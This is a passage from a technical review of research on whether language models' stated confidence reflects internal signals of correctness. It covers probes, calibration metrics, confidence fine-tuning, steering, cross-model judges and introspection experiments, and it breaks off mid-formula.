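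A probe can do well across many questions without being good at spotting errors. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* sampled ten answers to each question and looked separately at questions where the model gave both right and wrong answers. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral 3 8B. Picking the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question under every ordering of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. The "internal signal" in the argument therefore mostly reflects which questions the model knows the answer to.

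Models differ in how well their stated confidence reflects this signal before fine-tuning. The ten models that Yax and colleagues tested stated confidences that were almost unrelated to their accuracy (r = 0.04). But Qwen3-14B's stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about named entities, with an AUROC of 0.812 compared with the probe's 0.913. Its stated confidences were still much too high, with an ECE of 0.529.

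### Better calibration without new information

Calibration can improve without any new information reaching the stated number. The lookup table in the first section corrected Model B's stated confidence by changing 95% to 100% and 85% to 0%. This lowers ECE from 0.37 to 0 and leaves AUROC at 1. The table's only input is the number the model was about to write, so the new numbers depend on the same process as the old ones and use no further information from the hidden states.

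Isotonic regression does this with real models. It maps each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level, constrained so that the result never falls as stated confidence rises. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares this mapping, fitted on TriviaQA, with fine-tuning on probe scores. In the version shown here, the fine-tuning target is the probe's average score over all sampled answers to a question.

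| | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | Three other datasets: ECE | Three other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, original | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-14B, relabelled | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 3 8B, original | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Ministral 3 8B, relabelled | 0.020 | 0.669 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
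| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.031 | 0.894 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

On TriviaQA, relabelling lowered ECE about as much as fine-tuning did, without changing any weights. A low ECE on familiar questions is therefore no evidence about what happens inside the network. Guo and colleagues also lowered ECE from 0.357 to 0.185 by rescaling the untrained model's confidences with a single fitted parameter. This was more than half of the improvement they got from reinforcement learning.

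But relabelling can't explain all the results in the table. The fine-tuned models were much better calibrated than the relabelled ones on the other three datasets, and their AUROC was higher on every dataset.

### Better discrimination

Relabelling the confidence numbers without changing their order can't raise AUROC, so a higher AUROC means that the stated confidence now ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more often. This is stronger evidence than better calibration that the report follows the internal signal, but the improvement could still come from information other than the model's uncertainty.

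A model can score well on ECE and AUROC even if its reported confidence depends only on the topic of the question. Suppose half of a test is about capital cities, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half is about tax law, where it is right 30% of the time. If it reports 90% confidence for every answer about capitals and 30% for every answer about tax, its ECE is 0. Three quarters of its right answers are about capitals and seven eighths of its wrong ones are about tax, so a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one 66% of the time. Another 31% of comparisons are ties, which count half, so its AUROC is 0.81. That is higher than the 0.774 Gemma reached after its successful training run, even though this model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either topic.

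Surface features can also help. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* includes a logistic regression on the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the token probabilities and the stated confidence. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the regression had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.825 for the stated confidence alone. On the other datasets, its AUROC was 0.697, slightly below that of the stated confidence.

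The same paper has better evidence for the connection hypothesis, from a comparison of training labels. The researchers trained Qwen either on the probe's score for each answer or on the share of right answers to each question. The shares estimated the model's accuracy more closely than the probe did, but training on them led to worse calibration on the other datasets, with an ECE of 0.227 compared with 0.113 for the probe's scores.

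To find out why, the researchers mixed the two kinds of label. Labels that ranked the training examples by share but took their values from the probe scores gave an ECE of 0.233, while labels that ranked them by probe score but took their values from the shares gave 0.145. So the advantage came mainly from the probe's ranking. The researchers propose that this ranking depends only on the hidden states, which the network can learn to use, while the shares also contain differences that the hidden states don't encode and that the network can only memorize.

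The connection hypothesis would predict this, but smooth labels may also be easier to learn than irregular ones, whatever their source. Labels from a classifier that reads only the question text would be a good control. The fine-tuned models started from the base checkpoint, whereas the probe had read the reasoning model's hidden states. Starting from the reasoning model gave slightly worse results, with an ECE of 0.135, so the trained confidence evidently doesn't depend on the exact states that the probe read.

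### A forecaster and its probe

Calibration and discrimination clearly diverge in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that the company Eternis trained from Qwen3-8B to predict news events. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied it in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. The model reads a question, usually with several news articles, then reasons and states an answer with a probability. The researchers trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether the answer would prove right, and tested the probe on ten forecasts for each of 302 questions.

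The probe and the stated probability discriminated almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. The model's stated probabilities were overconfident above 50%. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The forecasting results support the narrower claim that the probe's confidence was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Overall, the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, though the two may have caught different errors. A lookup table that changed stated confidence from 93% to 70% and from 75% to 44% would provide much of the improvement in calibration. The probe had been calibrated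 by training on graded forecasts. In a separate mathematics experiment, Sarfati and colleagues also used graded answers to relabel a model's stated confidence, and its ECE was then 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe.

The probe's calibration also depended on its design, since another kind of probe fitted to the same network discriminated well but stayed overconfident. A low ECE therefore depends partly on the method that turns hidden states into a probability, not only on the network's internal signal.

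It is unclear whether Eternis trained this model to be calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues say only that the training method was based on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The dataset's prompts state that a forecast will score −(1 − p)² if it is right and −1 − p² if it is wrong. This is the RLCR reward minus 1, but the reward used in training may have been different. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes a related forecaster, trained on the same dataset with a reward that combined accuracy and a Brier score. The paper's ablations show that rewarding accuracy alone harms calibration. If Eternis rewarded only accuracy, the overconfidence is unsurprising and has little bearing on confidence training. If the reward included a Brier score, the result shows that such training can leave the stated confidence miscalibrated even when it discriminates as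 well as a probe.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning reveals what drives a forecast. In 1,303 tests, they removed one article from the prompt. The average stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs of the same prompt. Some of these 107 shifts may be noise, since each average covers only three replies. The reasoning disclosed the influence of false evidence more often. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on 2.5%.

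A probe's output tended to move with the stated probability in these experiments. The sizes of their changes had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the directions agreed in 84% of cases. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the directions agreed 78.5% of the time. This comes closer than any ECE to testing whether the report is faithful, because it measures whether the stated probability changes when the internal estimate does. But the same change in the prompt affects both numbers, so a predictor that only estimated how well the articles supported the answer could produce the same correlation.

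Much of the information in both numbers was available before the model began to reason. A probe at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. When a 32-billion-parameter version had to answer without reasoning, its confidence across questions was strongly correlated with the confidence it stated after reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

### Applying the old probe to the trained network

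Fitting a correctness probe before confidence training and applying it unchanged afterwards could separate the explanations. Both networks should process the same questions and answers, because otherwise a change in the model's answers could look like a change in the signal. If the old probe works as well as before and a refitted one does no better, that is evidence against the reshaping hypothesis but not against the other explanations.

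No published study seems to have applied one fixed correctness probe before and after confidence training. Results for other properties suggest that a probe fitted before the training would still work afterward. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), probes that separated true from false statements in the base version of Mistral 7B worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as probes fitted to that version.

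Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took probes that detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them to two successors of each model, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and one instruction-tuned. The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 17° to 35° between base model and successor, but the AUROC of the base model's probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

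A simple calculation shows why a turn of that size does little harm. Suppose the averages for right and wrong answers lie 1.5 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86 if both groups follow a bell curve. If the true direction turns by 30° and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, and its AUROC falls only to 0.82. In Tsatsos's experiments, the old probe kept even more of the separation than this calculation predicts.

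Two of Tsatsos's controls would also matter for confidence. In the models trained on reasoning, directions for 38 properties unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so a turn in the correctness direction would suggest reshaping only if it were larger than the turn in unrelated directions. In models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hidden states barely moved, with cosines of at least 0.9998 between the states before and after training. If confidence training by reinforcement learning changes the hidden states as little, the old probe would keep working almost automatically.

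### Refitting the probe and comparing directions

A refitted probe might find the same information as the old one or different information that predicts correctness equally well. The cosine between their weights can't settle this, as the worked cases with correlated features showed. The better comparison is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the same hidden states:

correlation = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

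where u and v are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. A high correlation would mean that the two probes read nearly the same thing, as the connection hypothesis predicts. A low correlation together with a higher AUROC would mean that the trained network holds new information at the end of the answer. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation before comparing directions, which corrects for differences in scale but not for correlations between coordinates.

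The nearest published comparison is the mathematics experiment by Sarfati and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B with the method from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which optimizes reasoning and confidence separately, and fitted one probe to the original model and another to the trained one. On 580 attempts at competition problems, the AUROC was 0.894 for the original model's probe and 0.929 for the trained model's.

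The probe result looks like a slightly sharper signal after training, but the two probes were fitted to different layers, and each was tested on its own model's answers. The AUROC of the models' token probabilities rose much more, from 0.752 to 0.865, so the trained model's errors may have been easier to detect. The questions used to fit the probe also overlapped with the trained model's training data. Sarfati and colleagues warn against concluding from the similar scores that confidence training leaves the representation unchanged, and they leave open whether it sharpens or degrades the signal.

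### Holding difficulty fixed

A report and a probe could agree overall because both reflect how hard the question is. A stricter test samples several answers to one question and checks whether the stated confidence rises and falls with the probe's score across them. A positive result would be evidence that the stated confidence doesn't depend on the question alone, but a negative result wouldn't refute the connection hypothesis, because the probe gives little information about answers to the same question.

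*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* shows that training may depend very little on differences between answers to the same question. Qwen's probe scores for individual answers correlated at 0.987 with the average for the question. Replacing each score with that average barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.928 to 0.930 on TriviaQA and from 0.783 to 0.785 on the other datasets. Almost everything the model learned from the probe could therefore have been about the question rather than the individual answer.

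A second version of the test would hold general difficulty fixed and let the model's own knowledge vary. Researchers could group questions that similar models answer correctly equally often, then check whether the trained report still follows this model's probe within each group. It should if the report is connected to the model's own signal, but it would not if the report only predicts general difficulty. The experiment that moved adapters between snapshots of one model is close to this test, but it measured correctness rather than agreement with a probe.

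### Steering along the old direction

Researchers would learn most from steering along the old probe's direction, as proposed in the previous section, if they did it both before and after training. If training connected the report to the existing signal, steering should have a weak effect on the stated number before training and a strong one after. If training built a new predictor, the effect should be weak both times. If training reshaped the signal, steering along the refitted probe's direction should work better than steering along the old one.

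The steering vector must not contain a hidden component of the confidence direction, because that would move the number even in a network that ignores the correctness signal. If v is the correctness direction and c is the confidence direction, researchers can remove the shared part:

v′ = v − ((v·c) / (c·c)) · c

Kumaran used this method to separate two steering vectors, one built from answer probabilities and one from stated confidence.

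Steering tests also need to account for the limits of the rating scale. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested steering on confidence ratings from 0 to 9. Steering along a direction linked to whether a model commits to its answer or backtracks changed the rating by less than 1 point on average, whatever the starting level. Steering along the confidence direction lowered ratings by more than 2 points at almost every level but raised them that much only when they started low, because a rating near 9 can't rise by more than 2 points. An average over all answers would have hidden much of the upward effect.

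Miao and Ungar have shown that the confidence direction partly survives instruction tuning. Steering vectors from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B moved the instruction-tuned version's average stated confidence to values between 11.4% and 95.8%. They take this as a sign that the model still has the underlying signal but fails to report it. But the vector controls the stated number, so the result shows only that this control survived instruction tuning, not that the correctness signal did.

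The previous section's study of Llama's answer uncertainty intervened on a trained network, and Cacioli patched the confidence token. But nobody seems to have steered a model along a correctness probe's direction both before and after confidence training.

### Shuffling the targets

Cacioli's shuffled-target control on Gemma can't separate the three hypotheses. Shuffling the targets only within each topic would be more informative. The model could then learn from the labels how often it is right about capitals or tax law, but not which of those answers are more likely to be wrong. If the trained confidence separated right from wrong answers between topics but not within them, as in the example above, the model would appear to have learned only each topic's success rate. If it also separated them within topics, that ability couldn't have come from the labels. It would most likely come from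 a signal the network already had, which training on topic averages had happened to connect to the report. No one appears to have tried this.

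## Self-knowledge or learned difficulty: what trained confidence tracks on new questions

Even if a trained confidence report separates right answers from wrong ones within a topic, its information could come from either of two sources. One is the model's own state, such as whether it can recall a particular fact. The other is learned difficulty, which is anything an outside observer could learn from the model's past answers about which questions it gets wrong.

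Suppose Models C and D each get 50 of 100 questions about rivers right and 20 of 100 questions about chess, but they know different facts. For example, C knows how long the Danube is but not where the Orinoco rises, and D knows the reverse. An observer who had seen only their scores by topic would give both models 50% on every river question. If the models' confidence reports rest on those scores, swapping the reports between models would not make them less accurate. If each report depends on its own model's internal state, it would be accurate for that model and much less accurate for the other.

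Kapoor and colleagues compare learned difficulty to predicting the mistakes of a friend who dabbles in many languages. A listener who has noted how often the friend goes wrong in each language can estimate the chance of a mistake by recognizing the language's sound, without understanding it. This works only for languages in the notes, so unfamiliar questions are the best way to distinguish learned difficulty from self-knowledge.

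### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The five datasets were MMLU-Pro and arithmetic, each in four-option and ten-option versions, and medical exam questions with four options. They kept whole categories out of training, so topics such as philosophy and ophthalmology appeared only in the tests.

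Accuracy here is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. If a model puts 94% on one of four options and 2% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.79 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 94% in one case and 2% in the other.

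The training added LoRA adapters and a linear read-out that turns the last hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, so the trained confidence is never written in words. Its correlation with accuracy on the test questions was 0.73, up from 0.04 for the percentages that the models wrote before training. Part of that increase may come from replacing words with a read-out, and fitting a read-out to the original models would have shown how much. The adapted networks could no longer answer questions, so they estimated the original models' accuracy rather than their own.

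The table shows the correlation of trained confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency. Positive numbers mean that confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency. The last column comes from a second set of models, with the read-out halfway through the network.

| Trained on | Tested on | Read-out at the end | Read-out in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.27 | +0.02 |
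| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medicine | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or medicine | New topics from the same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Confidence followed accuracy only when the test questions closely resembled the training questions, as they did in arithmetic. Yax and colleagues confirmed this for individual questions by measuring the distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. The greater this distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

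On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On many questions the model consistently chose a wrong option, so its accuracy was near zero, but its confidence was often high and never fell below 25%.

A good predictor would behave in much the same way if it knew how the model spread its probability but not which option was right. Suppose the favoured option has probability t, the other options share the rest equally, and the favoured option is right in a share a of such cases. The expected accuracy is then

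a·t + (1 − a)·(1 − t)/(M − 1)

With four options and a = 0.7, this is 25% when t is 0.25 and 66% when t is 0.94. It can't fall below 25% as long as the favoured option is right at least a quarter of the time. So although the training target was accuracy, following consistency may have been the best available way to predict accuracy on unfamiliar topics.

The models first learned to track consistency. Later in training, on MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, their confidence came to match their accuracy on each training question almost perfectly, but on the test topics it still followed consistency. The later gain therefore looks like memorization of which training questions the model gets wrong. In arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy instead of consistency almost at once.

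Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state, and accuracy tracking "third-person", because an observer could learn it from examples. On this account, self-knowledge is the signal that generalizes, but it can't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently. Detecting those requires learned difficulty, which works only on questions similar to ones where someone has already graded the model's answers.

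The arithmetic result doesn't fit the third-person label well. All the arithmetic test questions belonged to one category, multiplication by a one-digit number, so a model that had learned only a success rate for each category would have reported the same confidence every time. Yet Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on the four-option version. The network may have used finer features, such as the size of the numbers. It may also have learned from 108,000 graded problems to work out which product was right, which would be knowledge of arithmetic rather than self-knowledge.

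A read-out at the last layer could pick up consistency without the network having assessed anything, because that layer directly determines the answer probabilities. Placing the read-out in the middle of the network tested this explanation. The middle read-out was less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.55, but it still followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and medicine. It mostly no longer tracked accuracy in arithmetic, which would make sense if the network needs its later layers to check a product.

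The experiment doesn't establish that consistency tracking is self-knowledge in the sense of the river example. Questions that one model answers inconsistently may also get inconsistent answers from other models, so another model's hidden states might have predicted the same consistency. Yax and colleagues did not test this, but other researchers have run the equivalent test for correctness.

### Judging another model's answers

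Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, trained as a judge, separated LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 did itself. They also found that a classifier on sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate network computes from the text alone, did about as well as a probe on the answering model's frozen hidden states. They conclude that the uncertainty their method learns is probably not specific to one model.

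To find out how much of the result came from learned difficulty, they trained a judge on the usual questions and right-or-wrong labels but replaced the model's answers with incorrect options. The judge could then learn only which kinds of question the model tends to miss. It did about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than a judge trained on the model's own answers. Learned difficulty therefore explains a good deal of the result, and the rest depends on the answer itself.

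None of this rules out privileged access, meaning information about a model's correctness that only its own states contain. A judge that sees the answer can do well by knowing the subject, and Mistral 7B is generally the stronger model. Its advantage shows that knowing more about the world can help a judge more than access to the states that produced the answer.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tried to remove that advantage by hiding the answer. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether each of the two models would answer it correctly. Neither was noticeably better at predicting itself, and the paper reports accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. But Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have scored about as well or better. The comparison is therefore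 weak evidence about whether either model has privileged access to its own correctness.

Their tests with visible answers are more informative. After training on its own graded answers, Qwen3-8B judged its answers with an AUROC of 0.835. Training on graded answers from eight models, including its own, raised this to 0.867. The mixed training also made it better at judging Phi-3-mini, a model absent from that training, than a judge trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers (0.876 against 0.853). The mixed judge had about eight times as many examples, which may explain some of its lead. Still, most of what it learned wasn't tied to one model. In a version that saw only the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

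Judges transferred less well to new questions than to new models. The mixed judge, which had trained on MMLU, separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA as well as a judge trained there (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration was worse (ECE 0.105 against 0.023). Grading 5% of TriviaQA and relabelling the confidences lowered its ECE to 0.031. The judge's ranking of answers had therefore carried over to the new questions, and most of its calibration error came from the confidence values attached to that ranking.

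### Questions on which models differ

These comparisons can hide privileged access because models resemble one another so much. Suppose Models C and D each know half of the facts about rivers, and on 80% of the questions they are either both right or both wrong. A perfect reading of C's memory has an AUROC of 1 for C's answers and still has 0.8 for D's, although it contains nothing about D. On the 20% of questions where only one model is right, the same reading has an AUROC of 1 for C and 0 for D.

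Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied this idea to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict each model's correctness from hidden states at the end of the question, before any answer, using either the model's own states or another model's. The models agreed on correctness for about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no reliable advantage over probes on other models' states.

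On the questions where the models differed, the probe on a model's own states did better in all nine factual comparisons, but only slightly. Its advantage averaged over layers was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA when Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison. The advantage appeared only about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew from there, which would fit a signal that arises as the model retrieves a fact. The probe had no such advantage in mathematics, even on the questions where the models differed.

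Choosing these questions biases the test slightly. If another model's states carry information about that model's own success, a probe will learn to rely on that information, which will then mislead it where the two models differ. This could create a gap even if the target's own states contained no private information. But the other model's states would have to contain some, so the result would still be evidence that some models have private information.

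Ashuach and colleagues studied networks without confidence training, so their result concerns the information that such training could teach a model to report. On factual questions, the networks hold a modest amount of information about their own correctness that another model could not infer from the question. On mathematics, they seem to hold little of it. It is less clear whether trained confidence reports use this information, and the experiment that moved adapters between snapshots of one model suggests that they often rely on something else.

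Park and colleagues also tested their trained models on other question sets and in other languages, and report that the results support a general ability. Success in another language makes it unlikely that the models relied on English phrasing. It is weaker evidence against learned difficulty, because a question about an obscure composer is obscure in any language.

### From one confidence task to another

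If training improves a model's grasp of its own uncertainty, the improvement should appear however that uncertainty is measured. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by comparing their usual task, in which the model rates its confidence in a single answer, with a second task, in which it picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. In training for the second task, the correct choice was the question on which the model's sampled answers agreed more often.

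GPT-4.1-mini was trained on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, then tested on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). The table shows how accurate its confidence ratings were on these new subjects.

| | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | MetaMedQA: AUROC | MetaMedQA: ECE | LegalBench: AUROC | LegalBench: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
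| Trained on rating | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Trained on comparison | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Trained on both | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Rating training carried over to new subjects, but discrimination improved by only 0.04 to 0.06, compared with an average of 0.17 on familiar ones. On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse. Confidence that tracks how consistently a model answers would be unreliable on popular misconceptions, which a model tends to repeat. The model may also have kept a general level of confidence learned from its training questions, which were unusually hard for it. ECE can't distinguish between these two explanations.

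Training the model to rate its answers did not help it compare questions, or vice versa. On the new subjects, it picked the question with more consistent answers in about 60% of pairs before training, 58% after rating training, 67% after comparison training and 73% after training on both tasks.

Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learned rating and comparing as separate routines rather than as two expressions of one uncertainty signal. The results count against the reshaping hypothesis, because a sharper signal at the end of each question should have helped with both tasks. They are easier to reconcile with the connection hypothesis, in which one signal could feed both tasks but training on percentages connects it only to the tokens for percentages. Joint training would then connect the signal to both tasks, though this wouldn't explain why it also improved the ratings. Llama-3.1-70B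 is a further complication, because joint training improved its ratings on new subjects but left it worse at comparing questions than comparison training alone did, with 66% of choices matching consistency instead of 69%.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, by contrast, training Llama-3.1-8B to choose between answering and delegating improved its stated confidence. The difference may arise because delegating and rating both require judging a single question, while comparing requires weighing two questions against each other. The studies also measured success differently. Success in the Llama study meant that confidence matched the model's uncertainty between the options, while Steyvers and colleagues checked whether ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. No experiment has trained the same model on all three tasks.

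### Surface cues in the Delegate Game

A model could also choose when to delegate by recognizing questions that look hard. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduced the Delegate Game to try to measure this. The model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers or delegates each new question, aiming for the team to get as many right as possible. Ackerman separately tested which questions the model could answer alone.

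The analysis used partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a further variable explains. If x is the decision to answer, y is whether the model can answer correctly, and z is how easy the question looks, then

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

A correlation of 0.3 between decisions and correctness might look like modest self-knowledge even when apparent ease explains the whole relationship. This happens if apparent ease has a correlation of 0.6 with the decisions and 0.5 with correctness, because the numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.

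Ackerman controlled for several such cues at once, including topic, question length, the type of answer required and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between delegation and correctness was at most 0.3. The correlation was reliably above zero for many models, and newer models generally did better.

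A model might follow its internal uncertainty even when that uncertainty poorly predicts whether its answers are correct. Ackerman therefore used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities as well as correctness in the separate test. With entropy, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. But the difficulty cues often predicted delegation as well as entropy and correctness did, or better. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. Several models delegated more when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions.

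Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to beat both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones. Some of the others were reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Ackerman did not train them for the task. The remaining correlation could also come from cues the controls missed. The same analysis would be a useful check on models with confidence training, because their graded examples give them far more opportunity to learn what hard questions look like.

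### Training on states that researchers create

Researchers can change a model's hidden states without changing the text, so that the question contains no surface cues to the change. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small models to report such changes. They added a vector for a concept, such as "dust", to the hidden states of one sentence out of ten and asked the model which sentence they had changed.

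They chose this task because the simpler one, asking whether the model notices an injected thought, proved useless in Llama 3.1 8B. Injecting a vector made "Yes" more likely, but equally so for control questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The two effects had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so without the control questions, a general push towards "Yes" would have looked like introspection.

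Training raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's success at finding the sentence from 9.6% to 60.6%, averaged over layers and strengths. Guessing would give 10%. Larger models improved less, from 14.4% to 34.7% with 3 billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with 8 billion. Training on random noise instead of concept vectors helped the smallest model only slightly and the others not at all.

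Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so training seems mainly to have removed a tendency to choose the weaker injection. At the best combination of layer and strengths, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the transfer may be real in some settings. The larger models' average accuracy stayed below 50%.

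Training can make a report depend on hidden states, which matters for confidence because it shows that networks can learn the kind of link the connection hypothesis describes. But detecting an altered sentence is much easier than reporting uncertainty about a fact. A later token can find the altered sentence by attending to whichever position looks unusual, whereas uncertainty is part of the network's normal operation and doesn't stand out. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something has changed without reliably identifying its content.

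## Reading or steering the signal instead of training the report

Instead of fine-tuning a model, a developer can read its internal information about its own errors with a separate tool, or change its hidden states while it runs so that it states a different confidence level. The simplest option is to correct the stated confidence after the model has written it. None of these methods changes the model's weights.

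### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling replaces a stated confidence q with

q′ = σ(logit(q) / T), where logit(q) = ln(q / (1 − q))

The developer chooses the temperature T to fit a set of graded answers. If T is above 1, every number moves towards 50%. With T = 4, for example, 90% becomes 63% and 10% becomes 37%. The method takes almost no compute and works on closed models. Because it changes only the confidence numbers and keeps their order, it can't affect accuracy or AUROC.

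Temperature scaling also can't move a number from one side of 50% to the other. Suppose a model is right 25% of the time and always states 90%, which gives an ECE of 0.65. Raising T moves the stated number toward 50% and the ECE toward 0.25, but no temperature can lower the ECE below 0.25. Calibration improves a great deal, but every wrong answer still has a confidence above 50%.

Guo and colleagues compared rescaling with training on 500 questions that require combining several facts. All the methods started from the same Llama model.

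| | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.357 | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| P(True) | 0.340 | 39.7% | 24.4% |
| One temperature | 0.185 | 69.4% | 24.5% |
| A temperature for each answer | 0.166 | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Supervised, continuous targets | 0.226 | 7.3% | 21.1% |
| Supervised, four confidence levels | 0.204 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.036 | 3.2% | 27.4% |

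The adaptive version predicts a temperature for each answer from the stated confidence, the length of the response and answer, and the depth of the reasoning. With a single temperature, the share of overconfident errors fell from 88.5% to 69.4%, although it should not have changed. Guo and colleagues don't explain the drop, but rounding confidence values just above 50% down to 50% could have caused it.

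Reinforcement learning did best on all three measures, but temperature scaling is a weak baseline for a model that is usually wrong, because it can't move a confidence across 50%. Platt scaling can, because it adds an offset, and so can isotonic regression, but the comparison included neither. The size of the lead is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports higher ECEs on this dataset, 0.133 and 0.164, for what appears to be the same trained model, though the untrained model's figures are also higher there, at 0.647 and 0.407.

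The supervised results probably reflect the targets and the loss more than fine-tuning in general. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights on about 9,500 of the model's own replies, with targets based on how many words the answer shared with the answer key. Many wrong answers would have received the minimum target of 5%. With an ordinary token loss, a model can learn to write very low numbers too often, which would explain why theirs made few overconfident errors but was still poorly calibrated. The drop in accuracy is less certain, because 3.4 percentage points is only about 17 questions.

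### Perturbing the hidden states

A linear probe takes the least compute of any way to read the internal signal, since the network already computes the hidden states. In the RLCR comparisons with a probe and a classifier, these external tools did better than trained confidence in some tests and worse in others.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, developed a more elaborate reading called CCPS. It measures how easily a push to the hidden state makes the frozen model prefer a different token:

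1. For each token of the answer, take the last layer's hidden state that produced it.
2. Find the direction in which the probability of that token falls fastest.
3. Move the hidden state along this direction by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units, and compute the token probabilities each time.
4. Summarize the original probabilities and their changes in 75 features, such as the size of the push at which another token becomes the most probable.
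5. Use a small network, trained on graded answers, to turn the features into a probability that the answer is right.

The push comes so late that only the output matrix remains to be applied. If just two tokens a and b compete, with scores z_a and z_b and output vectors w_a and w_b, the push needed to switch them is

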